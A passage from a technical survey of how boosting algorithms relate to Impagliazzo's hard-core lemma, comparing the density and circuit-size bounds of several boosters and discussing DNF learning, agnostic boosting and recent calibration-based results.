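| The majority vote | The final predictor, with error below δ |

As written, steps 4 and 5 update a number for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, which is fine in an existence proof but impossible for a learner when n is large. The 2012 *Lecture 20* avoids this by filtering. The learner draws a labelled example from the uniform distribution, runs the circuits collected so far on it, and compares their votes with the label to obtain N(x). It then keeps the example with probability M(x). The kept examples follow exactly the distribution that IHA prescribes, and the learner computes weights only for the inputs it draws.

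The density also determines how long filtering takes. The Simons Institute's *Learning Models of Mathematical Objects* (2017), notes from a working group on these connections, explains that the time needed to simulate a measure is inversely proportional to its density. With δ = 0.1, the learner needs on average at most ten draws for each example it keeps while the loop runs.

The learner can also check the stopping rule by sampling. Barak and colleagues estimate a measure's density by averaging the weights of randomly drawn inputs, and the same method works here. To allow for sampling error, the learner would in practice stop slightly above or below δ.

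Since IHA calls its weak learner only on measures of density at least δ, it is a smooth booster.

### Starting from another distribution

Klivans and Servedio point out a limit to the match. Impagliazzo's proof shows only that IHA boosts on the uniform distribution over all n-bit inputs, while a booster in the PAC model has to work for any initial distribution D. A vote that errs on fewer than 1% of all possible inputs may be wrong nearly all the time under D if D favours those inputs.

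Klivans and Servedio fix this with a standard method. They draw a sample of m labelled examples from D, treat the sample as if it were the whole domain, and run IHA from the uniform distribution over it. Inputs that D favours appear in the sample more often, so the uniform distribution over the sample reflects D. If the target error is 1/m, the output must have error below 1/m on the sample, so it makes no mistakes there.

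A predictor can fit the whole sample just by memorising it, so the method needs to limit how flexible the predictors are. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. When the VC dimension is low compared with m, a predictor from the class that fits the whole sample is very likely to have a small error on D as well. Klivans and Servedio therefore require f to come from a class of low VC dimension.

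The final vote must also be simple, but it is more complicated than the predictors it combines. According to the Simons Institute notes, combining k predictors can multiply the VC dimension by about k. This is a problem for IHA if the vote has to be perfect on a sample of m examples. With a target error of 1/m, the bound on the number of rounds becomes 2m²/(3γ²), which is 24 million for m = 1,000 and γ = 1/6. The number of predictors this bound allows grows faster than m, so drawing more examples never guarantees a VC dimension well below m.

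Accepting a few mistakes on the sample removes the difficulty. To reach an error of 0.1 on D, for example, one can run IHA with a target error of 0.05 on the sample. IHA then needs at most 9,600 rounds, whatever the size of the sample. This limit on the rounds also limits the VC dimension of the vote, so a large enough sample will keep the error on D below 0.1.

A more direct repair is for the learner to filter examples drawn from D instead of from the uniform distribution, still keeping each with probability M(x). The draft in Skyum remarks that the lemma holds for an arbitrary starting distribution, and the 2012 *Lecture 20* makes the same remark about the booster. The elevator argument is unchanged because it bounds the scores of each input separately, and we can average those bounds over D. The density becomes the average weight of an input drawn from D, and it limits the error on D.

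In this version the distributions are smooth only relative to D, so no input receives more than 1/δ times the probability that D gives it. If D is concentrated on a few inputs, the weak learner must be able to handle similar concentration. In return, the proof needs no separate limit on the VC dimension of the vote. The weak learner's guarantee already applies to fresh inputs from each filtered distribution, and the bound on the final error follows from those guarantees, with no fixed sample that the vote could memorise.

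## What each booster gives: rounds, density and circuit size

The general theorem turns any suitable booster into a hard-core lemma, and the booster determines the lemma's parameters. IHA gives a measure with a good density, δ, but a small circuit size s′, only γ²δ²s up to a constant factor. Klivans and Servedio noticed that boosters from learning theory take fewer rounds, which makes s′ larger, but produce more concentrated distributions, which lowers the density. Most later gains came from boosters that improve either density or size without worsening the other. The figures below again use δ = 1%, γ = 5% and s equal to a billion gates, and leave out constant factors unless they come with an exact formula.

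### Nisan's minimax proof

Nisan's proof is nonconstructive and loses far less circuit size than IHA. It treats the lemma as a zero-sum game in which one player picks a measure of density at least δ and the other picks a circuit of size s′. The second player's payoff is the circuit's advantage on the measure. Suppose that for every such measure some circuit of size s′ has advantage greater than γ. Then, by the minimax theorem, a single distribution over these circuits has average advantage at least γ on every such measure.

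A majority vote over T circuits drawn from this mixture is right on nearly all inputs. Call an input bad if a random circuit from the mixture is right on it with probability at most 1/2 + γ/2. The bad inputs make up at most a fraction (1 − γ)δ of the domain. If there were more, we could add other inputs until the set had density δ, and the mixture's advantage on that set would be below γ. On each remaining input, the vote errs with probability at most e^(−γ²T/2). To keep the total error within δ, these errors can cover at most γδ of the domain, so T has to be of order log(1/γδ)/γ². That makes s′ of order γ²s/log(1/γδ), or about 329,000 gates in the example.

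*A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives a more recent proof along the lines of Nisan's. It removes γ from the logarithm and yields a single measure that works for every γ, whereas the measures that boosters produce depend on the γ chosen at the start. On the paper's measure, circuits of 543,000 gates have an advantage of at most 5%, and circuits of 21,700 gates have an advantage of at most 1%.

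### Freund's two boosters

Freund's boost-by-majority algorithm fixes the number of rounds in advance, at order log(1/δ)/γ², and outputs a majority vote. It weights each input by the probability that the current circuit's vote will decide the outcome, assuming each later circuit is independently right on that input with probability 1/2 + γ.

In the third round of a five-round run with γ = 0.1, two later votes remain. If both earlier circuits were wrong on an input, the current vote is decisive only if both later votes are right, which has probability 0.6² = 0.36. If exactly one earlier circuit was right, the current vote is decisive when exactly one later vote is right, which has probability 0.48. If both earlier circuits were right, both later votes must be wrong, which has probability 0.16. Dividing these probabilities by the largest gives weights of 0.75, 1 and 0.33.

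An input that both circuits got wrong therefore has less weight than one on which they split. Late in a long run, an input that far more circuits got wrong than right has almost no weight, because the remaining votes are very unlikely to correct the majority. Boost-by-majority therefore lacks IHA's guarantee that the density never falls below the error. Klivans and Servedio, using an analysis by Jeffrey Jackson, put the density of its distributions at order δ². In the example, s′ rises to 543,000 gates, but the hard-core measure has a density of only 0.01%.

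Freund's later filtering booster needs the same number of rounds, up to a constant factor. When the weights in a round add up to very little, it tosses a coin for that round's vote instead of calling the weak learner, since that vote affects the final result on only a few inputs. The lemma needs a circuit without coin tosses, but at least one sequence of tosses does no worse than the average, so that sequence can be built into the circuit. The density is of order δγ/log(1/δ), or 0.011% in the example.

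### Why composing two boosters helps

Boost-by-majority loses density when the target error is small, while the filtering booster loses it when the weak learner's advantage is small. Klivans and Servedio therefore used a two-level algorithm, also due to Freund, which uses boost-by-majority to handle the small advantage and the filtering booster to reach the small target error.

At the lower level, boost-by-majority combines predictors with advantage γ into one with error 1/4. This takes on the order of 1/γ² rounds, and the density falls only by a constant factor because the target error is a constant. At the upper level, the filtering booster uses the whole lower level as its weak learner. Its predictors therefore have advantage 1/4 instead of γ, so it needs only about log(1/δ) rounds to reach error δ, and its density is of order δ/log(1/δ).

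Each upper round contains a full run of the lower booster, so the round counts multiply, giving log(1/δ)/γ² rounds in total, no more than either booster needs alone. If the upper level raises an input's probability by at most a factor of 1/d₁ and the lower level by at most another 1/d₂, the combined distribution has density at least d₁d₂. In the example, this is about 0.22%, roughly 20 times what either booster achieves alone. Klivans and Servedio concluded that no proof by boosting could improve the order of s′, since Freund had shown that every booster needs at least on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² rounds.

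The density was still a logarithmic factor below δ. Lu and colleagues credit the journal version, Klivans and Servedio (2003), *Boosting and Hard-Core Set Construction*, with raising it to δ/2 at the same s′. Kale describes the method as accumulating small hard-core sets.

Accumulation works because one small hard-core set cannot contain all of a circuit's errors. If we set aside a hard-core set of density 0.22%, every circuit of size s still errs on inputs outside it that make up at least 0.78% of the whole domain. We can therefore run the booster again, starting from the uniform distribution on the remaining inputs, to get a second set. As long as the sets found so far cover less than δ/2 of the domain, the errors outside them cover at least δ/2. In the example, three sets are enough to reach a density of 0.5%.

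Repetition barely affects s′, since each run uses the original hardness of f against circuits of size s. The union is also hard-core, because a circuit's advantage on it is a weighted average of its advantages on the disjoint sets that form it.

### Why AdaBoost fails

AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² rounds and combines its predictors in a single weighted vote. If its distributions were smooth, it would match the best s′ without any composition.

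After each round, AdaBoost lowers the weight of the inputs that the last predictor got right until that predictor is right on exactly half of the new distribution. If the predictor was right on 55% of the weight, the inputs it got wrong go from 45% of the weight to 50%, so each of them becomes 1.11 times as probable. AdaBoost doesn't limit how often this can happen to the same input.

If the circuits miss the same millionth of the inputs 100 times in a row, the probability of each of those inputs rises to about 37,600 times its uniform value, and the density falls below 0.003%. The circuits can still be right on 55% of the weight in every round, since these inputs have less than 4% of it. A run with δ = 1% and γ = 5% takes well over a thousand rounds, so 100 repeated errors are quite possible. The proof of the lemma would fail for such a distribution.

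Concentrated weights also cause trouble when the data is noisy. Servedio's *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* considers a weak learner that works as long as no more than 10% of its examples are corrupt. If 1% of the original sample is corrupt and the booster gives some examples 20 times their uniform weight, the corrupt share can reach 20%. A booster that never gives an example more than ten times its uniform weight keeps the corrupt share within the 10% limit.

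Servedio's SmoothBoost algorithm enforces such a limit by capping every weight at 1. Like IHA, it gives full weight to inputs on which the vote is behind and stops when the density falls below δ. As an input's lead grows, SmoothBoost reduces the input's weight by a constant factor per vote, whereas IHA subtracts a constant amount. SmoothBoost also subtracts a small allowance from the lead in each round, so that the final vote is right by a margin on most inputs. It needs fewer than 2/(δγ²√(1 − γ)) rounds, about 82,000 in the example, compared with IHA's bound of 2.7 million. MadaBoost, a similar algorithm by Carlos Domingo and Osamu Watanabe, has a bound of 80,000. Both bounds still grow in proportion to 1/δ rather than log(1/δ).

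### Reweighting and projecting

Kale's 2007 algorithm achieves density δ in the smaller number of rounds. In each round, it reweights inputs by constant factors, as AdaBoost does, then corrects the weights so that the density never falls below δ. Kale took the correction step from work by Manfred Warmuth and Dima Kuzmin. Barak and colleagues restated the algorithm for measures and made it efficient on domains too large to list.

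Their version starts with a measure M that gives every input weight δ, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a circuit with advantage at least γ on M.
2. Multiply the weight of every input that the circuit gets right by 1 − γ, and leave the other weights alone. Call the result N (which is now a measure, not a count of votes).
3. Find the smallest number c ≥ 1 for which the measure min(1, c·N) has density δ.
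4. Use min(1, c·N) as the new M.

After the last round, the algorithm outputs the majority vote of all the circuits.

Step 2 lowers the total weight, and steps 3 and 4 restore it. Rescaling N to density δ alone could push some weights above 1, so the formula min(1, c·N) caps those weights at 1 and scales the others slightly more to compensate.

For example, in one round on a domain of five inputs, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the weights must add up to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The circuit must be right on at least 1/2 + γ = 60% of the weight. It is wrong only on the first input, which has weight 0.95, so it is right on 1.55/2.5 = 62%.

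| Input | Old weight M | Circuit | After step 2 (N) | Rescaled without a cap | New weight min(1, c·N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | wrong | 0.950 | 1.013 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.600 | right | 0.540 | 0.576 | 0.581 |
| 3 | 0.450 | right | 0.405 | 0.432 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 0.300 | right | 0.270 | 0.288 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.200 | right | 0.180 | 0.192 | 0.194 |
| Total | 2.500 | | 2.345 | 2.500 | 2.500 |

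Rescaling alone would multiply N by 2.5/2.345 = 1.066 and push the first weight above 1. That weight is therefore capped at 1, and the other four must add up to 1.5. They add up to 1.395 in N, so c is 1.5/1.395 = 1.075. The first input still gains weight relative to the rest, as in AdaBoost, but it can never have more than 1/2.5 = 40% of the distribution.

### Why the projection does no harm

Changing the weights after each update might seem to undo the booster's progress. To show that it does not, Barak and colleagues measure how far a measure B is from a measure A by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

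D(A‖B) = Σ [A(x) ln(A(x)/B(x)) + B(x) − A(x)],

where the sum runs over all inputs. The divergence is zero if A and B are equal and positive otherwise. Barak and colleagues prove that, among all measures of density at least δ, min(1, c·N) is the one with the smallest divergence from N. It is therefore the projection of N onto the set of dense measures.

This set is convex because an average of two dense measures is also dense. Lev Bregman proved in 1967 that projecting N onto a convex set never increases the divergence between any measure A in the set and the current measure. Similarly, in ordinary geometry, if a point lies outside a convex region, moving it to the nearest point of the region brings it closer to every point inside.

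The proof applies this theorem to the inputs that the final vote gets wrong. Suppose that after T rounds the vote is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the domain. Let A be the measure that gives weight 1 to exactly δ·2ⁿ of these inputs and weight 0 to all others. Then A has density δ, so no projection increases the divergence from A to the current measure. Every weight starts at δ, so the initial divergence is ln(1/δ) per chosen input.

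Step 2 changes the divergence in two ways:

- For each chosen input that the circuit gets right, it rises by at most γ(1 + γ), because that input's weight moves further from 1.
- It falls by γ times the total weight that the circuit gets right, which is at least γ(1/2 + γ) for each chosen input, because M has density δ.

The final majority is wrong on every chosen input, so over the whole run, the circuits are right on each of them at most half the time. The average change per round, for each chosen input, is therefore at most

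γ(1 + γ)/2 − γ(1/2 + γ) = −γ²/2.

The divergence starts at ln(1/δ) per chosen input and cannot become negative, so T is at most 2 ln(1/δ)/γ². If the algorithm runs any longer, its vote must have error below δ. For δ = 1% and γ = 5%, 3,685 rounds are enough.

The logarithm comes from measuring weights by ratios. To concentrate on the chosen inputs, the measure M has to raise their weights from δ to 1, a factor of 1/δ, by repeated multiplication. If M became concentrated on these inputs, a circuit with an advantage on M would have to be right on more than half of them, but on average the circuits are right on at most half.

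### Finding the projection by sampling

A learner has to estimate c by sampling. Barak and colleagues do this with a binary search, estimating the density for each candidate value. The search is short because step 2 removes at most a fraction γ of the total weight, so c is never larger than 1/(1 − γ). For an arbitrary measure, c could be very large, because if nearly all the weight sits on inputs that already have weight 1, only a very large c can raise the tiny weights of the others enough.

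As with IHA, the learner computes weights only for the inputs it draws. It starts each weight at δ and repeats the updates with the stored circuits and values of c. Because c may be inexact, Barak and colleagues accept a slightly larger divergence after each projection. This cancels at most half of the guaranteed progress, so the bound doubles to 4 ln(1/δ)/γ², or about 7,370 rounds in the example.

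Kale's original version has a bound twice as large again, but gives a stronger guarantee. On all but a fraction δ of the inputs, a fraction of at least 1/2 + γ/4 of the votes are correct, which is 51.25% when γ = 5%.

### The parameters compared

The table gives the density and size for each method, with constant factors left out. The last two columns are for δ = 1%, γ = 5% and s = 10⁹, using natural logarithms.

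| Method | Density | Size s′ | Density in the example | s′ in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo's IHA | δ | γ²δ²s | 1% | 250 |
| Nisan's minimax proof | δ | γ²s/log(1/γδ) | 1% | 329,000 |
| Boost-by-majority | δ² | γ²s/log(1/δ) | 0.01% | 543,000 |
| Freund's filtering booster | δγ/log(1/δ) | γ²s/log(1/δ) | 0.011% | 543,000 |
| Two-level combination | δ/log(1/δ) | γ²s/log(1/δ) | 0.22% | 543,000 |
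| Accumulated hard-core sets | δ/2 | γ²s/log(1/δ) | 0.5% | 543,000 |
| SmoothBoost | δ | γ²δs | 1% | 25,000 |
| Update and projection | δ | γ²s/log(1/δ) | 1% | 543,000 |

Differences of two or three times in the last column mean little, because the bounds hide different constant factors. For example, with the exact bound of 2 ln(1/δ)/γ² rounds, the projection method guarantees about 271,000 gates instead of 543,000. But the gap between 250 and several hundred thousand is far too large to come from constant factors.

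Kale's algorithm improves density by only a factor of two over the accumulated sets and does not improve the order of s′. Its main advantage is simplicity, since it uses one booster instead of two, accumulates no sets, and produces a final circuit that is a single majority vote rather than the two-level combination's majority of majorities.

None of these methods reaches Holenstein's optimal density of 2δ, but Kumar records that s′ in Holenstein's proof is only of order γ²s/n. For a function on 40-bit inputs, the example would then give about 62,500 gates, so doubling the density reduces s′ by a factor of nearly nine.

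## From hard-core constructions back to learning algorithms

IHA proves the hard-core lemma and is also a booster, but the lemma alone is not one. Its contrapositive guarantees only that if every dense measure has a small circuit with an advantage, then some larger circuit is right on almost all inputs. A learner has to find that larger circuit, and it cannot try every candidate, because there may be about 10^(6.5 million) circuits even at the reduced size s′ of the earlier examples.

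IHA can be turned into a learning algorithm because it only needs a circuit with an advantage on a measure it has just computed, and a weak learner can supply one. Nisan's minimax proof does not help here, because it shows only that a suitable mixture of circuits exists.

### What a learner needs

The weak learner needs labelled examples from each measure M. The booster can provide them by filtering, as it did for IHA, if it can compute M(x) quickly for a single labelled input and M is dense enough that the filter does not reject nearly every draw. Smoothness therefore keeps the running time down as well as making the hard-core set large.

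The booster also needs a way to determine when to stop, and it must succeed with high probability, whereas an existence proof needs only one successful run.

The uniform hard-core lemma of Barak and colleagues, where "uniform" means that one algorithm handles every input length, meets all these conditions. Suppose an algorithm A can look up the weight of any input under a measure of density δ, and returns a circuit with advantage γ on that measure. Then there is an algorithm B that can query f, calls A once per round for O(log(1/δ)/γ²) rounds, and outputs a majority vote with error at most δ. B fails with only a small probability η, chosen in advance.

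B constructs its measures by the projection method described in the previous section. It needs no stopping test because the bound T on the number of rounds is known beforehand. Each approximate projection may fail with probability at most η/T, which keeps the total probability of failure below η.

Most of B's own work goes into estimating densities. The proof needs a relative precision of γ²/4, or about 0.06% when γ = 5%. At a density of 1%, this takes on the order of 256 million sampled inputs per estimate, ignoring logarithmic factors. The sample size doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs.

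The hardness result that follows is weaker than the lemma for circuits. If no efficient algorithm computes f with error at most δ, then every efficient algorithm fails on some measure of density δ. Different algorithms may fail on different measures, whereas that lemma gives a single measure hard for every small circuit. Holenstein had already proved a uniform lemma, but the final circuit in that proof grows polynomially with 1/δ instead of logarithmically.

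### Learning DNF formulas

Klivans and Servedio used the converse direction to speed up a well-known learning algorithm. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of input bits or their negations, such as

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND NOT x₅ AND x₈).

Every yes/no function has a DNF formula, though it may need many terms. In this part, s is the number of terms, not circuit size. Valiant asked in 1984 whether DNF formulas can be PAC learned efficiently. Ten years later, Jeffrey Jackson answered an easier version of the question with an algorithm called the Harmonic Sieve. It learns DNF formulas under the uniform distribution using membership queries, so it can obtain f(x) for any input x it chooses.

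The Sieve boosts parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of input bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. For every distribution, some parity has an advantage of order 1/s. To see why, let f be +1 where the formula is true and −1 where it is false, and let each of the formula's s terms be 1 or 0. Twice the sum of the terms, minus 1, is −1 where the formula is false and at least 1 where it is true, so multiplying it by f gives at least 1 on every input.

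Each term is also a signed average of parities. For example,

x₁ AND x₂ = (1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁₂)/4,

where each χ is +1 if its set of bits contains an even number of 1s and −1 otherwise. The doubled sum minus 1 is therefore a combination of parities whose coefficients have a total size of at most 2s + 1. Since its average product with f is at least 1, at least one parity or its negation must have an average product with f of at least 1/(2s + 1). This average product, called the correlation, is twice the advantage. For a formula with ten terms, some parity or its negation thus has an advantage of at least 1/42, or 2.4%.

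There are 2ⁿ parities, too many to test one by one. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin uses membership queries to find those that correlate well with f under the uniform distribution. To handle another distribution D, the Sieve multiplies f(x) by the ratio of D(x) to the uniform probability and looks for a parity that correlates with the product. The largest value of this ratio is the peak weight, which equals 1/density. A high peak weight makes the correlations harder to estimate by sampling. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Klivans and Servedio give the time for one call as n · s⁶ · (peak weight)⁶.

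Multiplying this by the number of rounds gives the total running time. With γ of order 1/s, the factor 1/γ² in the number of rounds becomes s². The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and its last column uses n = 100, s = 10 and δ = 1%.

| Booster | Rounds | Peak weight | Time per round | Total time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost-by-majority, as in Jackson's Sieve | s² | 1/δ² | ns⁶/δ¹² | ns⁸/δ¹² | 10³⁴ |
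| IHA | s²/δ² | 1/δ | ns⁶/δ⁶ | ns⁸/δ⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Two-level combination | s² | 1/δ | ns⁶/δ⁶ | ns⁸/δ⁶ | 10²² |

In the example, IHA needs 10,000 times as many rounds as boost-by-majority, but each round takes a trillionth of the computation. IHA's many rounds gave it the weakest circuit bound in the previous section. Here, its smoothness saves far more computation than the extra rounds add, because the running time of each round depends on the sixth power of the peak weight. The two-level combination has few rounds and, up to a logarithmic factor, the same peak weight as IHA. IHA's restriction to a uniform starting distribution does not matter, since the Sieve learns under that distribution.

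These bounds are still far from practical. There are only about 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits, so for these values Jackson's bound is worse than querying every input.

Barak and colleagues removed another factor of order log⁶(1/δ); for δ = 1%, ln⁶(1/δ) is about 9,500. Their projection keeps the peak weight at 1/δ, while the two-level combination has a peak weight of log(1/δ)/δ.

*More Efficient PAC-learning of DNF with Membership Queries Under the Uniform Distribution*, by Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, gives a faster search for parities, which further reduces the time per round to r · s² · (peak weight)², where r is the number of input bits that affect f. The total time is rs⁴/δ⁴ with boost-by-majority and rs⁴/δ² with the two-level combination. In the example, these are 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁰ if all 100 bits affect f. The smoother booster is still faster, but now by a factor of 1/δ² instead of 1/δ⁶.

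### When no predictor fits perfectly

The PAC model assumes that the target function belongs to a known class. In practice, some labels may be wrong, or the class may be too simple. Agnostic learning therefore allows the labels to come from any function f and requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best function c in a given class. If c has error opt, a strong agnostic learner achieves error opt + ε for any chosen ε > 0. A weak agnostic learner returns a predictor with advantage γ whenever some function in the class has an advantage of at least α.

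This makes boosting harder. Suppose c is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the booster concentrates on a measure of density 15% that gives full weight to all of those inputs. Then c is right on only a third of the weight, and the weak learner may return nothing useful. But on any measure of density above 20%, c's errors make up less than half the weight.

Vitaly Feldman's *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* formalizes this observation by proving that hard-core constructions with the optimal density of 2δ yield agnostic boosters. For δ = opt + α, such a construction outputs a predictor with error at most δ if, for each measure of density 2δ that it builds, it receives a predictor with advantage γ on that measure. A weak agnostic learner can supply these predictors, as the following steps show for one such measure M.

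1. The inputs that c gets wrong carry weight at most opt, as a fraction of the whole domain. Since the total weight is 2·opt + 2α, c is right on weight at least opt + 2α.
2. Draw inputs from the original distribution. Keep each label with probability M(x), and otherwise replace it with the result of a coin toss.
3. Every predictor is right half the time on the replaced labels. The advantage of c on the new data is therefore half the difference between its right and wrong weight, which is at least α.
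4. By its guarantee, the weak agnostic learner returns a predictor g with advantage γ on the new data.
5. All of g's advantage comes from the kept labels, which make up a fraction 2δ of the data. On M itself, its advantage is thus at least γ/(2δ), which is no smaller than γ.

With opt = 10% and α = 1%, M has a density of 22%, and c is right on at least 12 of those 22 percentage points. On the relabelled data, c is right on these 12% and on half of the remaining 78%, for a total of at least 51%, which is just enough for the weak learner's guarantee to apply. The final predictor has error at most 11%. IHA's error guarantee equals the density of its measures, so its bound would be 22%.

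Feldman points out that both Holenstein's construction and that of Barak and colleagues have the required density. To achieve this, Barak and colleagues keep the circuits from their booster but combine them by a method of Holenstein's instead of a plain majority vote. This change halves the guaranteed error. The argument also covers random labels. An input that has the label 1 with probability 70% can be treated as two inputs, one with the label 1 and 70% of the original input's probability, and one with the opposite label and the remaining 30%.

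### A booster that changes the labels

Replacing some labels with coin tosses lets the weak learner receive inputs from the original distribution in every round. Ordinary boosting needs more than a weak learner for the uniform distribution, as Kearns and Valiant's result on monotone functions showed. Feldman's theorem does not contradict that result, because a weak agnostic learner must handle arbitrary labels. A learner that works only when f is monotone has no guarantee once coin tosses have replaced some of the labels.

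In the slides *Agnostic Boosting*, Feldman describes the change as splitting an example instead of reducing its weight. Where an ordinary booster might give an example a weight of 0.6, the new method keeps a total weight of 1, giving 0.8 to a copy with the original label and 0.2 to a copy with the opposite label. The difference is 0.6, so the example contributes as much to a predictor's correlation as it would with a weight of 0.6. Gopalan and colleagues call this change of perspective crucial to agnostic boosting on a fixed distribution.

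Feldman also designed a booster directly around this idea. It keeps a function h(x) with values between −1 and 1, whose sign is the current prediction and whose size is a kind of confidence. It starts with h = 0 everywhere. In each round, it gives every input a random label whose average is (f(x) − h(x))/2, where f is again +1 or −1. For an input with f(x) = 1:

| h(x) | Average label | Chance of the label +1 |
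|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

An input thus gets a uniformly random label if h is right about it with full confidence, and keeps its true label if h is wrong about it with full confidence. If the weak learner returns a predictor g with advantage γ on these labels, the booster adds γ·g to h and clips the result to [−1, 1].

Each such update brings h closer to f, measured by the average of (f − h)². An advantage of γ means that the average of g·(f − h)/2 is at least 2γ, so the average of g·(f − h) is at least 4γ. Expanding the square gives

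average of (f − h − γg)² ≤ average of (f − h)² − 2γ · 4γ + γ²,

a fall of at least 7γ². Cutting off the values cannot increase the distance, because f is never outside the range. Since the squared distance starts at 1 and cannot be negative, there are at most 1/(7γ²) updates, or 57 for γ = 5%. (Feldman's proof uses a looser bound of 3γ² per update, which allows 133.)

Unlike in ordinary boosting, the number of updates does not depend on the target error, because the weak learner's task gets harder as the labels get noisier. If coin tosses replace 80% of the labels, a 5% advantage on all the data requires a 25% advantage on the remaining 20%.

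### The balancing step

When the weak learner finds nothing, every function in the class has an advantage below α on the current labels. For c in particular, the average of c·(f − h) is at most 4α. The average of c·f is 1 − 2·opt, so the average of c·h is at least 1 − 2·opt − 4α. This means h agrees with c about as well as f does, but may still be too confident on inputs where it is wrong.

Feldman's booster therefore tests the negation of its own prediction, −sign(h), on the relabelled data. If the negation has an advantage of more than ε/2, the booster uses it as an update, which makes h less confident. If not, the average of f·sign(h) is at most 2ε below the average of |h|, and the average of |h| is at least the average of c·h. Together, these bounds imply that sign(h) has error at most opt + 2α + ε.

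The 2α drops to α if the average label is f(x) − h(x), clipped to [−1, 1], instead of (f(x) − h(x))/2. This means keeping the true label with probability 1 if h(x) is 0 or has the wrong sign, and with probability 1 − |h(x)| otherwise. Impagliazzo's rule for the weights in IHA has the same form.

The balancing step is also why this booster's hard-core measure has nearly optimal density. If sign(h) is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, these have full weight and contribute δ to the density. Since the negation of sign(h) has almost no advantage, the inputs that sign(h) gets right must carry nearly as much weight, so the total density is at least 2δ − ε. IHA has no such step, and the inputs that its vote gets right may carry very little weight when it stops.

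Relabelling simplifies the Harmonic Sieve too. The inputs always follow the uniform distribution, so the booster can use the search for parities without adapting it to other distributions. Relabelling also works for agnostic learning of decision trees, which classify an input by checking one bit at a time. If a tree with s leaves has advantage τ, then some parity or its negation has advantage at least τ/s, so Goldreich and Levin's algorithm serves as a weak agnostic learner. Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and Adam Klivans had already found an algorithm for this problem, but with a more delicate proof.

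### Kalai and Kanade's version

Kalai and Kanade's *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting* independently introduced a relabelling booster, based on MadaBoost, at about the same time. The booster keeps every label that the current vote gets wrong and replaces each of the others with a coin toss, with a probability that increases with the vote's lead. Every round also includes the negation of the current prediction as a candidate.

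Their proof compares the accuracy of the current prediction with that of c. Relabelling only randomises labels that the current prediction gets right, so it cannot reduce c's lead. If c had a clear lead before, then on the new labels either c does better than chance, and the weak learner can find something useful, or the current prediction does worse than chance, and its negation is useful.

Philip Long and Servedio had shown earlier that a large family of boosters, including AdaBoost, can fail when labels contain random errors. Kalai and Kanade avoid this problem by using the negated prediction and assuming a weak learner that can handle arbitrary noise. Their booster performed much like MadaBoost in preliminary experiments, which suggests that the changes needed for the proof matter less in practice.

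### Recent results

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the link in two directions. In *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes*, Prairie and Tan (2026) start from hardness amplification by XOR, the original motive for the hard-core lemma, but do not use hard-core measures. They join k labelled examples into one long input, label it with the XOR of the k labels, and train the weak learner on such inputs. They treat the resulting predictor as a badly corrupted encoding of f, decode it into a short list of candidates, at least one of which is accurate, and use fresh labelled examples to choose among them.

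Under the uniform distribution, this method calls the weak learner once, while the relabelling boosters need on the order of 1/γ² calls. But the class must contain the XOR of k copies of each of its functions, with k of order log(1/γ)/δ. For δ = 1% and γ = 5%, k is about 430 if we ignore the constant, so a 40-bit problem grows to about 17,000 bits.

In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) obtain agnostic learners and hard-core measures from the same kind of function, an estimate p(x) of the probability that the answer is 1. They build p by calling a weak agnostic learner repeatedly, and they require it to be calibrated and multiaccurate. Calibrated means that among the inputs with p(x) = 0.2, for instance, the answer is 1 in about 20% of cases. Multiaccurate means that no function in the class correlates noticeably with the differences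 between the true answers and p. Rounding such a p to 0 or 1 gives a predictor nearly as good as the best function in the class.

For the hard-core lemma, they use a weighted form of multiaccuracy and define the measure

M(x) = |f(x) − p(x)| / max(p(x), 1 − p(x)).

Among the inputs with p(x) = 0.2, the rounded prediction is 0, which is wrong for 20% of them. The misclassified inputs get weight 1, and the other 80% get weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each group contributes 0.2 to the average weight, so the average is 0.4, twice the error. The same holds for every other value of p, so the density of M is twice the error of the rounded predictor. If f is δ-hard for circuits large enough to compute that predictor, the density is at least 2δ. Calibration serves the same purpose here as Feldman's balancing step, and weighted multiaccuracy ensures that no small circuit has an advantage on M.

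An earlier proof of the optimal density by this route required p to be calibrated on every subgroup that a function in the class can pick out. According to Casacuberta and colleagues, that proof combines on the order of 1/(γ¹²δ⁶) small circuits, while theirs needs only 1/(γ²δ²). For δ = 1% and γ = 5%, the number falls from about 4 × 10²⁷ to 4 million. If the original circuits have a billion gates, s′ is then about 250, the same as for IHA, but the density is twice as high.

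## An exact equality between learning loss and hard-core density

The boosters and hard-core constructions described so far match only up to constants, logarithms and sometimes a factor of two in density. In *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, Gopalan and colleagues prove an exact equality between a loss that a learner tries to minimise and the greatest possible density of a hard-core measure. To get equality, they measure the learner's success by the hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes.

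### Hinge loss and the equality

As in the previous section, let f(x) be +1 or −1. Let h₁, …, hₘ be a finite class of predictors that also answer +1 or −1. A weighted combination

F(x) = λ₁h₁(x) + … + λₘhₘ(x)

gives every input a score, which combines a prediction and a confidence like h(x) in Feldman's booster. The weights may be negative. The product f(x)F(x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss of F at x is

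max(0, 1 − f(x)F(x)).

| Margin | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |

The loss is zero for a correct answer with a margin of at least 1 and positive for a correct answer with a smaller margin. For a wrong answer, the loss increases with confidence.

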